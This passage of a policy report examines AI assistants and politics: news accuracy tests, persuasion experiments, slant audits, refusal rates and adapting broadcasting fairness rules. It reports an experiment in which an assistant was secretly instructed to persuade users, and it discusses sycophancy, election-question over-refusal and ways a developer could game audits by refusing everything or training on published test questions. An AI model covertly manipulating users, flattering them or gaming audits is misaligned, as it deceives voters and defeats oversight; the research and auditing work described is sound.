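How often the assistants' answers had problems depended heavily on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving and disputed stories, which are often the ones that matter most in politics.

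There are reasons not to treat the 45 percent figure as a general error rate. The prompts asked each assistant to use the participating broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have caused sourcing problems that ordinary questions would not. The judges worked for organisations that compete with assistants for the public's attention. Without similar marks for human journalism, it is hard to say how much worse the assistants were than a hurried news bulletin.

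The results are also a year and a half old, and the models have improved greatly since. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in the second. If that rate of improvement continued, the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how often today's assistants are wrong.

Simon reports that 72 percent of people who used AI for news trusted the answers. But when he and his colleagues asked why people used AI, 64 percent chose faster and easier answers, and only 21 percent said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

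### Can an assistant change votes?

An assistant could be accurate and still favour one side, for example by choosing only facts that help that side. Two large studies from late 2025 tested how much a model can persuade people when researchers tell it to.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports a study in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared people who had talked to a persuasive model with people who had not.

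The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points. The August 2024 version, which was probably the same size, moved it by less than 9, so the developer's later training made a substantial difference. Conversations with GPT-4o were about 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

The most effective strategy was to supply a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so such a conversation can expose someone to opposing views and still leave them knowing less.

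The *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found effects of around 10 points.

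Later work extends these results from opinions to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults that used models to encourage people to sign a real petition or donate money. It is less clear how AI compares with human persuaders. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot was no more effective than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. However, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI did better than skilled people when both used text.

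In all of these experiments, researchers arranged the political conversations. Velez and colleagues studied more ordinary use by building their own assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began in August 2026. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an unmodified version, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

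Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the secret persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 percent still never saw basic income mentioned. Even among people who did receive an argument, the estimated effect was only about 0.07, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a conversation on the subject.

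The secrecy was imperfect too. Participants in this group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion, and it is fairly reassuring. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they paid people to use the assistant regularly. But their instructions were restrained, and they did not retrain the model to persuade, as a determined company could. Even a small effect might decide a close election if it reached every user of a popular assistant.

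The result is less reassuring for people who ask for advice. Someone who asks an assistant for help choosing between two judges has started the kind of focused conversation that persuaded people in the survey experiments. A slanted assistant could then influence their choice without having to bring up the subject itself.

### Slant, voting advice and refusals

Developers say they want their assistants to be even-handed, and some publish their own tests of this. Outside researchers have tended to find that the assistants lean left. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, conclude from earlier work that most models appear liberal and centred on the United States, although they can lean conservative on particular issues.

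In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Giving the models a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

Because Republicans and Democrats agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. But an answer can seem slanted without being wrong. People who reject the science of global warming may see an accurate account of it as slanted, and changing the account to please them would be false balance.

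The Dutch data protection authority found a different kind of distortion shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave four chatbots sets of political positions and asked which party a voter with those positions should choose. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so more than 80 percent of the time. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the positions exactly matched theirs.

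A left-right scale would miss much of this, because the chatbots favoured one party on each side and the parties that lost out included several in the centre. The chatbots also performed badly at a task for which the Netherlands already has good tools. Established voting guides compare a user's answers with the parties' stated positions.

An AI assistant that refuses to answer avoids favouring anyone, much as a talk show can satisfy the equal-time rule by inviting no candidates. In 2024 Copilot and Gemini blocked many election questions. Stanusch and colleagues tested both assistants and ChatGPT in ten languages during that year's European and American elections and found major inconsistencies between languages, so two citizens of the European Union could get different access to information about the same election depending on the language they used.

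Refusals now seem to be rare. In the EBU and BBC tests, assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) regularly asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent across models. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1.

These rates may not apply to real questions, because answering a voter is a different task from repeating an encyclopedia. The unannounced changes in what the models refused are probably the more important finding. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion medication. Users who were refused had no way of knowing that the same request had worked a few weeks earlier.

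### The same answer for everyone, or a flattering one for each

Kuenzler and Schmid raise two opposite concerns about AI assistants. If a few companies' assistants answer most questions, the public may hear one version of every issue, with the same omissions. Or each assistant may learn what its user believes and repeat it back, so that citizens no longer share even basic facts.

The Dutch test supports the first point, since voters with different views got the same recommendations. The Grok episode does too, because one change affected conversations on many different subjects. Westwood and his colleagues found the lean in nearly all the models, which suggests that switching to another company's assistant might not help much.

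There is less evidence for the second concern. Models tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy, and the EBU and BBC list it among the problems in a guide for developers. Taylor's conversation is a weak example of this, because she asked for progressive sources and said what she wanted to achieve. Giving someone the voter guides they ask for is very different from telling them that their opinions are correct. The guides may also have been more useful to her than a neutral summary.

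The *Science* study found that personalisation had a small effect on whether arguments change people's minds. This does not settle whether personalisation is harmful, because a flattering assistant would do harm by leaving people's views unchanged.

Both worries could be justified, but for different questions. An assistant will probably give most people much the same answer about who is on the ballot or how a bill works. Its answers are likely to differ when people reveal their politics and ask what to think or how to vote. A good test would send identical questions from accounts with different histories and measure how much the facts, sources and conclusions in the answers overlap. Nobody can say which tendency is stronger until someone runs this test on the main assistants and repeats it as they change.

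### What remains unmeasured

That test would also help with shared exposure, the first measure of the common information base. Surveys show how many people use assistants, and Anthropic's figures show how often politics comes up, but neither shows whether two users encounter the same issues. Their exposure may overlap more than the private format suggests if assistants draw on the same few news organisations. Zhang reports Ofcom's finding that 80 percent of British adults had received news from the BBC in the past month, including through other services. It is unclear how much of that news came through an assistant and whether users recognised it as the BBC's.

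The accuracy tests do not show how assistants affect shared factual knowledge, because journalists marked what the assistants wrote, not what readers remembered or would otherwise have known. Simply comparing users with other people would be misleading, since those who get news from chatbots tend to be keen on news already. Researchers could avoid this problem by adapting the design that Velez and colleagues used to measure attitudes. They would assign people to different assistants, or to none, and then test their knowledge of current affairs as Strömbäck did in Sweden.

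Experiments show what can happen when chatbots expose people to opposing views, but not what normally happens outside research. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot whose party and opinions the researchers controlled, and conversations that defied people's expectations of the other party reduced hostility. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they carried on for seven with a model that was trying to change their minds. These people had signed up for research, however, and it is still unknown how often people ask an assistant for the best case against their own view, or get it without asking.

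## Applying balance and equal-treatment rules to assistants

Four broadcasting duties could in principle make assistants show people more than one side: the duty to air contrasting views, the right of reply, comparable time for candidates and the duty to cover public issues. Regulators wrote all four for stations, which have a limited schedule and a public signal that assistants lack.

A station that aired a reply gave up time it could have used for something else. An assistant can add a second view in a few sentences at almost no cost to the company, so the company lacks one of the main reasons stations had for avoiding controversy. But readers' patience is limited, so an answer that sets out eight positions on housing policy may be less useful than one that sets out three.

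Complaints would work badly because conversations with assistants are private, so regulators or researchers would have to test assistants by asking them questions. This improves on the fairness doctrine in one way, since a tester can send an assistant a thousand questions in an afternoon. But tests show how an assistant usually behaves, and can't show what it told a particular voter.

Rebuilt with these differences in mind, the four rules might look like this:

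| Rule | Trigger | What the assistant owes | To whom | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A user asks an open question about a disputed public issue, or asks for one side's case | The main positions with their best arguments, or equally good help whichever side the user asks for | The user | Send matched requests from opposing sides |
| Reply | An answer makes a false and damaging claim about an identifiable person | A correction in later answers on the subject | The person, and later users | The person reports the claim, and a tester repeats the question many times |
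| Candidate parity | A user asks about a candidate or a race | The same kinds of information, equally well sourced, for every qualified candidate | Voters and candidates | Ask the same question about each candidate |
| Coverage | A user asks about a public issue | A substantive, up-to-date answer | The user | Ask about a changing list of current issues and record refusals |

The reply rule changes most when applied to assistants. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that a local councillor took bribes, that conversation is over by the time the councillor hears about it, and the assistant may never repeat the claim. The company could search its records for everyone who saw the claim and send them a correction, which no radio station could have done, but those records are private conversations. Correcting future answers is less intrusive, but it mostly reaches people who were never misled.

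For an assistant, parity between candidates means a duty of equal treatment instead of equal time. A voter who asks about one candidate for judge doesn't need a paragraph on each of the others. But if another voter asks about a rival, the answer should be as thorough and current.

### What developers already do

Some companies have adopted parts of these rules voluntarily. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, contains something close to a contrast duty. The assistant should describe significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention according to how widely each view is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. On factual questions, it should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the laws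 and competing perspectives without taking a side. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights, so the assistant should say clearly that slavery is wrong.

These are only defaults. A user can ask for a one-sided essay, and a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can tell the assistant to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the business's customers may not know about that instruction. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It published test scenarios at the same time so that outsiders can see how closely its models follow the Model Spec.

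Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and give the best case for most viewpoints when asked. In training, it rewards answers that show traits such as being impossible to identify as conservative or liberal. It also publishes the system prompt for its own app, which makes it easier to rule out hidden political instructions. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, a document used in training that mostly explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways.

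Both companies test the results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model marks each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
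- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. They did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, and charged liberal questions affected their answers more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the rate among political responses could be as high as 1 percent. The test left out web search, so it does not show whether ChatGPT favours some news sources over others.

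### How a paired-prompt audit works

Anthropic uses a paired-prompt audit, which sends an assistant matched requests from opposing political sides and compares the responses. One prompt might ask for an essay arguing for Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an essay arguing for Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both sides got similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

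In Anthropic's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. This may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, though Gemini got the highest score under the same condition.

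An invented example shows how to analyse such an audit. Suppose an auditor sends an assistant 500 matched pairs and records only whether it helped:

| | Helped with right-framed request | Did not help with right-framed request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with left-framed request | 415 | 45 | 460 |
| Did not help with left-framed request | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 430 | 70 | 500 |

The assistant helped with 92 percent of the left-framed requests and 86 percent of the right-framed ones, a gap of 6 percentage points. The pairs in which it treated both sides alike cancel out, so the gap comes entirely from the other 60:

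*gap = (45 − 15) / 500 = 0.06*

*standard error = √(45 + 15 − (45 − 15)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.015*

The 95 percent interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 to 9 points. If the assistant had no lean, the 60 uneven pairs should split about equally, and a split as lopsided as 45 to 15 would occur less than once in a thousand audits. The auditor can be confident that the assistant helped the left more often on requests like these, but much less confident about the size of the difference. Matching the requests makes the estimate more precise, since two unrelated sets of 500 requests with the same totals would give an interval of about 2 to 10 points.

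Unlike this gap, an even-handedness score doesn't show whether an assistant favours one side. Judged only on whether it helped, the invented assistant treated 440 of the 500 pairs alike, or 88 percent. It would have scored the same if the 60 uneven pairs had split 30 to 30 between the two sides. An auditor should therefore publish both the score and the gap.

### What the number misses

The 415 pairs in which the assistant helped both sides could still contain a lot of bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 was asked to attack two religions. It wrote a long critique of Christianity, with ten headings, but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam and criticised particular laws, governments and movements instead. A tester who counted only refusals might record that it had engaged with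 both requests.

Phan and colleagues therefore gave models separate scores for consistent framing and helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38 percent on framing and 76 percent on helpfulness. The best existing model in their main comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47 and 88 percent. These scores are far below those in Anthropic's test, but they don't show that models became more biased, because the framing judge checked for 38 specific rhetorical techniques and so had many more chances to find a fault.

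An average can also hide a large bias on one subject. In the invented audit, the whole gap might come from 100 pairs about immigration, with a 30-point gap on those pairs and none on anything else. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12,318 pairs from 11 models and 16 languages. The judge marked 14.5 percent of all pairs as uneven, but between 25 and 40 percent of those on gender, immigration and climate change. The imbalance was in the same direction in every model.

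Results also depend on which model does the grading. When Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same pairs, the share they called even-handed ranged from 86 to 97 percent, though the models agreed on which topics were worst. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains one such disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 percent. The models agreed more often, but they could be making the same mistakes.

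Small changes in wording cause differences in a model's answers that have nothing to do with politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models analyse legally equivalent conflicts between different countries, controls for this by rewording the opening sentence without swapping the countries and measuring how much the answers change. An auditor of domestic politics could do the same by comparing answers to two differently worded left-framed requests. The auditor should also avoid relying on many variations of a few topics, because the variations are not independent and the true uncertainty would be wider than 3 to 9 points.

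Finally, most audits check one answer to one short request. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through role-plays that developed over several turns. The models expressed more values, and did so more strongly, than when they answered direct political questions. An assistant might therefore pass a single-question audit and still take sides in a long conversation.

### Which questions have two sides?

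An audit can only compare requests that someone has judged to be equivalent. If one request asks for an argument that vaccines cause autism and the other for an argument that they don't, treating them equally would be false balance. But leaving out every subject on which politicians make false claims would exclude too much. It is better to separate facts from policies. Amayuelas and colleagues asked for the case for and against environmental policies, which climate science alone cannot settle, so uneven treatment there is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. Accuracy might still justify some unevenness, because an essay against a policy may rest on false claims about the science, which a careful model might qualify.

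Governments face the same difficulty when they demand neutral AI. A July 2025 US order was meant to keep "woke" systems out of government use, but three months later it was still unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

Auditors also have to decide which people and ideas to treat as opposites. Phan and colleagues pair Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and socialism with capitalism. Another auditor might pair Reagan with Franklin Roosevelt and get a different result. Auditors who use pairs also assume that there are two sides. That assumption is awkward even in the United States and much worse in a country with a dozen parties, as the Dutch test of voting advice showed.

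Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, compared many parties using perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They reasoned that a fair model should assign every party's texts equal probability. Across ten models and 37 languages, perplexity was higher for far-right and nationalist parties than for social-democratic ones. This does not prove political bias, since a party's texts could have high perplexity simply because they use unusual language. But perplexity was correlated with how well models translate political texts, which suggests that models serve some parties worse than others. Additional training barely changed the pattern, so a company may not be able to remove it with better instructions.

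The next problem is who should speak for each side. Under the fairness doctrine, a station could invite a supporter of a view to argue for it. An assistant normally writes both cases itself, and it may write one of them weakly. Anthropic says Claude should pass an ideological Turing test, meaning that it should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. An auditor can check this by showing the answers to people who hold the view. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) mentions feedback sessions with civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Such groups can point out a caricature, but they may not be typical of the people they claim to represent.

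### Is refusing neutral?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because it favours the prevailing account. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. It adds that a refusal might prevent members of a minority from learning their rights.

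These arguments work better for information than for advice. A voter who can't find out where a candidate stands on rent control has lost something, especially if the candidate is little known. If an assistant explains where every candidate stands but declines to pick one, the voter has lost much less. An assistant can reasonably refuse to recommend a candidate if it refuses for all of them.

### Can an assistant be neutral at all?

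Fisher and colleagues think complete political neutrality is impossible, for several reasons. A moderate position halfway between left and right is still a political position. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. It is also hard to verify, because nobody can predict all the consequences of an answer or be certain of a developer's intentions. Models also learn biases from human writing and human ratings. Because their answers vary randomly, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

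Other studies support part of this. Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write passages for a position, against it and neutrally, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. The effect differed by topic, so no language was consistently more conservative than another. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the effect may come from the translations. Systematic differences accounted for only 12 percent of the total variation, and most of the rest came from how the request was worded. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, likewise found that a model's apparent political position depends heavily on the test's language, instructions and answer format.

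Instead of complete neutrality, Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations:

| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | People may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
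| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | It ignores what individual users need |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own leaning | It may reinforce what they already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the assistant's known biases | The biases remain |
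| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among assistants with different leanings | Some views may lack the money to build one |

Some of these are hard to reconcile. Uniform neutrality gives a liberal and a conservative the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives each an answer that suits their views, so it is hard to call both neutral. Reflective neutrality would also reduce people's exposure to opposing views, which the broadcasting rules were meant to increase. Neutrality through diversity has the same flaw as balancing GB News with a left-wing channel, because many people would use only one assistant.

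Fisher and colleagues discuss some replies to their argument. One is that a limited form of neutrality is possible for people who start from values such as tolerance. Another is that neutrality may be undesirable, because some users want an assistant with opinions and American companies have a right to free speech.

An auditor can notice unequal treatment without finding the exact centre of politics. Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency. In their example, a person who hates cats is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. Likewise, an auditor doesn't need to decide which party is right to see that an assistant mocks one and refuses to mock the other. Someone still has to judge which cases to compare, but people with different politics may find it easier to agree on fair comparisons than on a neutral answer.

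Models also differ a great deal in how often they take sides. When Fisher and colleagues tested models current in early 2025, GPT-4o presented several views in 99 percent of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 21 percent. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75 percent of the time. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that developers have considerable control over this behavior.

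### How the rebuilt rules might fail

A company could pass a simple paired-prompt audit by having its assistant refuse every political request, since the gap between paired responses would then be zero. This would be much like *The View* dealing with equal time by not booking candidates in close races. A less obvious evasion is to add so many caveats to every answer that neither side gets a usable argument. Phan and colleagues point out that scoring helpfulness separately catches both.

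They also showed that a developer can improve both scores at once. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with a reward that was zero for broken answers and low for fence-sitting, even when the framing was balanced. Its framing score rose from 21 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 percent. Because they trained and tested it on the same list of rhetorical faults, part of the gain may reflect training for the test. But they used a different judge for the final scores, and the model also improved on some tests it had not trained for. Since an assistant has no airtime to lose, balance need not make it avoid a topic.

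False balance is harder to prevent. In CJR's *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (2020), the public policy professor Philip Napoli argues that the doctrine let tobacco companies answer news reports about cancer with the false claim that smoking had no meaningful link to it. A contrast duty for assistants could have the same result if it applied to questions of fact. It should therefore apply only to disputes about values and policy and to questions on which experts really disagree, and a separate test should check accuracy. Officials who decided which disputes qualified would have a lot of power, and Napoli notes that the Johnson and Nixon administrations used the doctrine to counter bad press.

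Companies could also train their models on the published questions, so auditors would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that some outside groups may try to promote their views by influencing the data models learn from. That would change the models' answers without anyone making a complaint.

Organised complainants would be the main problem with a right of reply. The Democratic campaign against right-wing radio in the 1960s relied on about a thousand letters, and an organisation could now use AI to write a hundred thousand. If companies had to investigate every complaint, the cheapest response would be to stop their assistants from discussing named people, and politicians would escape scrutiny along with everyone else.

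A narrower rule that covered only factual claims, and required the person to supply evidence that the claim was false, would avoid most of these problems. It would also guard against false balance, because a minister who merely disliked an accurate summary of a corruption inquiry would get nothing. The rule would be useful for correcting mistakes but would do little to expose people to opposing views.

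**Candidate parity** is the rule that transfers best to assistants. Election authorities publish a list of candidates, so nobody has to decide how many sides there are. A tester can ask the same question about each candidate and compare how accurate, current and well sourced the answers are. Including minor candidates also has little downside, since even a joke candidate who got on the ballot would gain only an accurate description. An assistant that can describe one candidate in a crowded primary can describe the others when someone asks, without taking up hours of television time.

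An equal-treatment rule would need a minimum standard, because an assistant could otherwise comply by refusing to discuss any candidate. The standard might require the assistant to say who is standing, what office they seek and what positions they have published. False balance is less of a danger, since an assistant can report that a candidate denies climate change and explain that the evidence contradicts the candidate.

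Some unfairness would remain, because there are often few sources on little-known candidates and a general comparison can't discuss dozens of people at equal length. Lerner and Yvon's results also suggest that models may handle some parties' texts less well. Testers should therefore check whether the assistant found and accurately used what each candidate had published, without expecting answers of the same length. The rule would also apply to only a small share of conversations, though these include conversations about the low-profile races in which voters most need help.

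Part of the duty to cover public issues is easy to apply to assistants, because a tester can ask about current issues and record which ones the assistant avoids. OpenAI tells its models never to avoid a topic solely because it is controversial. To prevent false balance, testers would have to reward accurate and substantive answers without requiring two sides on every issue. They would also have to choose the issues themselves, or organised groups would compete to get their causes onto the list.

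But the original duty was meant to bring public affairs to people who had not sought them out, and a duty to answer questions cannot do that. A stronger rule could require assistants to raise public issues without being asked. Many users would find this intrusive, and whoever chose the issues would greatly influence what the public thought about.

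## Applying public service duties to assistants

Public service broadcasting funded news and placed it where people would come across it, but left the wording to editors. Governments could similarly require AI companies to use and credit certain news sources, or help those sources get paid. They could also fund a public assistant, or require every assistant to show the same short notice before an election. These measures wouldn't require officials to judge whether an answer is balanced, but someone would still have to choose the sources and write the notices.

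### Whose news assistants use now

AI companies currently choose the sources their assistants use. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and examined more than 2,500 links. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58 percent of its answers, the Telegraph in 4 percent and the Daily Mail in none. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC, Britain's most popular news source, but Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, used it for about half of the queries that produced a summary.

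Contracts and blocking explain some of this. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies from using its content. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Perplexity cited the BBC in 36 percent of its answers, even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The BBC had threatened to sue Perplexity the year before.

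The test was small, and the companies may have changed their sources since, but the difference between 58 percent and nothing is too large to be chance. On average, 34 percent of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single outlet. This concentration may increase shared exposure, because many users get their facts from the same newspaper, but it is worse for exposure to opposing views. Few users are likely to know that a licensing deal may have affected what they read.

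### How a source rule would work

An assistant that searches the web collects pages that might answer the question, scores them for relevance and reads the best few. A prominence rule could raise the scores of designated sources. Suppose that someone asks why a bus route is closing, and that the assistant reads the three pages with the highest scores. The figures here are invented:

| Page | Relevance | With a bonus of 0.15 for a designated source |
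|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper (not designated) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Campaign group | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Transport researcher's blog | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Public broadcaster (designated) | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The bonus brings in the broadcaster's story but pushes out the researcher's more relevant page. The assistant could keep both by reading the broadcaster's story as a fourth page, which would cost the company very little. Unlike a television guide, which has only one first position, an assistant can always read another page. So a rule that made assistants check at least one relevant designated source would do less harm than a rule that changed the ranking.

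Users also need to know where the facts came from. A credit rule would require the assistant to name the source next to the claim and link to the page. This could harm the source's reputation if the assistant gets the story wrong. *Watch this space* (2026), a consultation paper from the British culture department (DCMS), reports that in the BBC's first round of tests, 19 percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Today's models are probably better, but a rule that made assistants cite the BBC more often would also lead them to attribute more of their errors to the BBC.

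Both rules work only if the assistant searches. An assistant answering from training alone has no pages to choose between, so a source rule would also have to require it to search when asked about current affairs. Like the duty to cover public issues, a source rule would not help people who never ask about those issues.

### What the law already requires

The prominence rule in Britain's Media Act of 2024 does not cover what an assistant reads. The act was not fully in force when the law firm CMS wrote *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media* in mid-2026. In June 2026 the government proposed a separate prominence rule for trustworthy news on social media and possibly video platforms. It did not propose one for assistants, but it said any new prominence rule for news should be able to adapt to advances in AI.

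Ministers plan to ask the platforms to act voluntarily first and may legislate if they refuse, according to Press Gazette's *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube*. In late September the government had still not decided whether to force them. *'Platforms Will Push Back'* (Taylor, 2026) examined whether the plan was workable.

Competition law has gone further in Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed rules on 3 June 2026 on how Google uses web content in AI, explained in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must take reasonable steps to credit that content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach it. Publishers can withhold their content from Google's AI without being ranked lower in ordinary search results. Google has nine months to introduce controls for individual pages, according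 to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today*.

The credit rule is looser than many publishers wanted. The CMA's draft guidance referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, and the CMA dropped the phrase, partly because it is technically difficult to tell which sources shaped an answer. The CMA also decided against a special complaints procedure for misattributed content, since Google's index covers several billion websites. Google has a lot of discretion over how to show credit, because it may take design and the user's experience into account.

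The CMA can impose the rule because of Google's strong position in search, so it does not apply to ChatGPT. Publishers can withhold their content from Google's Gemini assistant too, but Google has to credit them only in AI features within search. The rule protects anyone who puts content on the web, so a site that publishes hoaxes has the same claim to credit as the BBC.

Two weeks later the CMA also required Google to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features (*Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026). A ranking bonus for a few named broadcasters would be hard to reconcile with this requirement unless Parliament wrote it into law. Checking one extra source would probably conflict less with the requirement.

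The EU's Media Freedom Act mostly protects news organisations from interference. Besides its provisions on public broadcasters, it requires very large platforms to warn recognised media before suspending their content, and it lets people change the default settings that determine which media services their devices offer. The Act does not require AI assistants to use any particular source.

### Who chooses the trustworthy sources

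Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) calls this question "a definitional minefield". The British government has not settled on criteria, but suggests starting from the Online Safety Act of 2023. That act recognises broadcasters, as well as British publishers whose main purpose is news and which have several contributors, editorial control, a standards code and a way to handle complaints.

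These criteria are mostly procedural, so officials would not need to assess an outlet's politics. The resulting list would presumably include GB News as well as the BBC and the Guardian. But a list that broad would change little, because ChatGPT could keep relying on the Guardian and still comply. A short list would have more effect, but it would also give whoever wrote it influence over which version of events most people read.

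The danger is greatest where a government controls its public broadcaster. If Hungary under Viktor Orbán had required assistants to consult the public broadcaster, they would have spread the government's version of the news to people who had stopped watching the broadcaster. A designation rule therefore needs a test of independence applied by someone other than the government. Even that would give limited protection where the governing party has also filled the regulator with its supporters.

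New outlets have a different complaint, which is that the list favours established publishers. A journalist who publishes alone would fail the requirement for several contributors, however good the reporting. Established publishers would gain readers from being on the list, which would help them stay ahead. Letting assistants use any other source as well would limit this damage. Requiring them to also check a local outlet for local questions would limit it too, and would improve answers about the races that national news covers worst. The government has said that its own scheme could include local publishers.

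### Blocking, licensing and lost visits

A source rule cannot work if the source refuses to take part. In television, British law deals with this by requiring public service broadcasters to offer their services to distributors, and distributors to carry them. Public broadcasters have so far asked AI companies for something closer to a veto. The European Broadcasting Union's code for these companies first demands that they use news content only with the originator's permission (EBU, 2025). The EBU's members also want fair payment and clear credit.

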